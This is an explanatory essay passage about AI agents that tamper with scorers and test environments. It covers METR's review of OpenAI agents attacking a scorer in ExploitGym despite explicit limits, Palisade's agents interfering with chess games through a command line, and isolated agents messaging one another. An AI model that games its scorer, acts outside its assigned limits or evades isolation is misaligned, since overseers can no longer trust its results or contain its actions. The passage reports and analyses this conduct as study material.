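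Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, because the specified flaw gave no way to break into the program. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without breaking in, but they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any string obtained in the wrong way. METR judged that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built the check the agents expected, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had.

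This judgement about motive comes mostly from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand very long records to examine. They left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data didn't include all the messages. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

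The objection to Palisade's wording is weaker here. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Ward cites Girish Gupta of Redwood Research, who read the public versions of the ExploitGym prompts and found explicit limits on targets and methods. Gupta concluded that the agents weren't following instructions, assuming OpenAI hadn't radically changed those prompts. OpenAI had also deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in released products.

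In chess, the rules decide the result, and no legal move can change those rules. An agent's result usually comes from a scorer, which is another program. The agent can try to raise its score by doing the task better or by changing the scorer, and if the task is impossible, only changing the scorer can work.

### Sealed programs that affect their computers

A program that can only make moves in a game can still affect the computer it runs on. In one well-known case, programs evolved to play noughts and crosses on a board that could grow, and one learned to make the board so large that its rivals crashed trying to process it. For example, if a rival stores each square in one byte of memory, a board a million squares wide and a million high needs a terabyte.

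The crash depended on how the rivals stored the board, which isn't part of noughts and crosses as a mathematical game. A closed set of moves limits what a player can do within the game, but those moves may still have effects outside it.

Chess is better protected from this trick because its board always has 64 squares. Stockfish isn't completely exempt, because Fishtest accepts changes that win more games and could in principle accept one that slowed down the opponent's program. This is unlikely, since people write each change and others can read it.

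Palisade's agents could inspect the computer during a game and look for another way to win, whereas evolution only kept a variant that happened to win. Fixing one weakness would not have stopped the agents from looking for others. Stockfish cannot look for such weaknesses because it searches only legal moves.

### Rules as limits and rules as instructions

Stockfish's only options are legal chess moves. An agent with a command line can also run any command the computer accepts. An agent told to play chess is supposed to use only the legal moves, but it may not comply. Clearer instructions can make it comply more often, as "Don't cheat!" did, but they don't remove the other options.

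Whether a system can tamper with a chess game depends on what it is connected to. When Kolasani and colleagues tested o3 at legal chess, it had no way to change the stored position. When Palisade gave the same model a command line, it usually interfered with the game.

Developers can therefore bring an agent closer to logical chess by taking away its tools, but this also limits the work it can do. The US standards agency NIST points out that the ability to run code lets an agent interact very flexibly with its surroundings, but also gives it many new, unintended ways to complete a task. An agent that repairs software needs much of this flexibility, and nobody can list in advance every command it should use. Its developers can block some actions, such as connecting to the internet, but have to leave other limits as instructions. The blocks can also fail, as OpenAI's did when agents it had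 meant to isolate began messaging one another.
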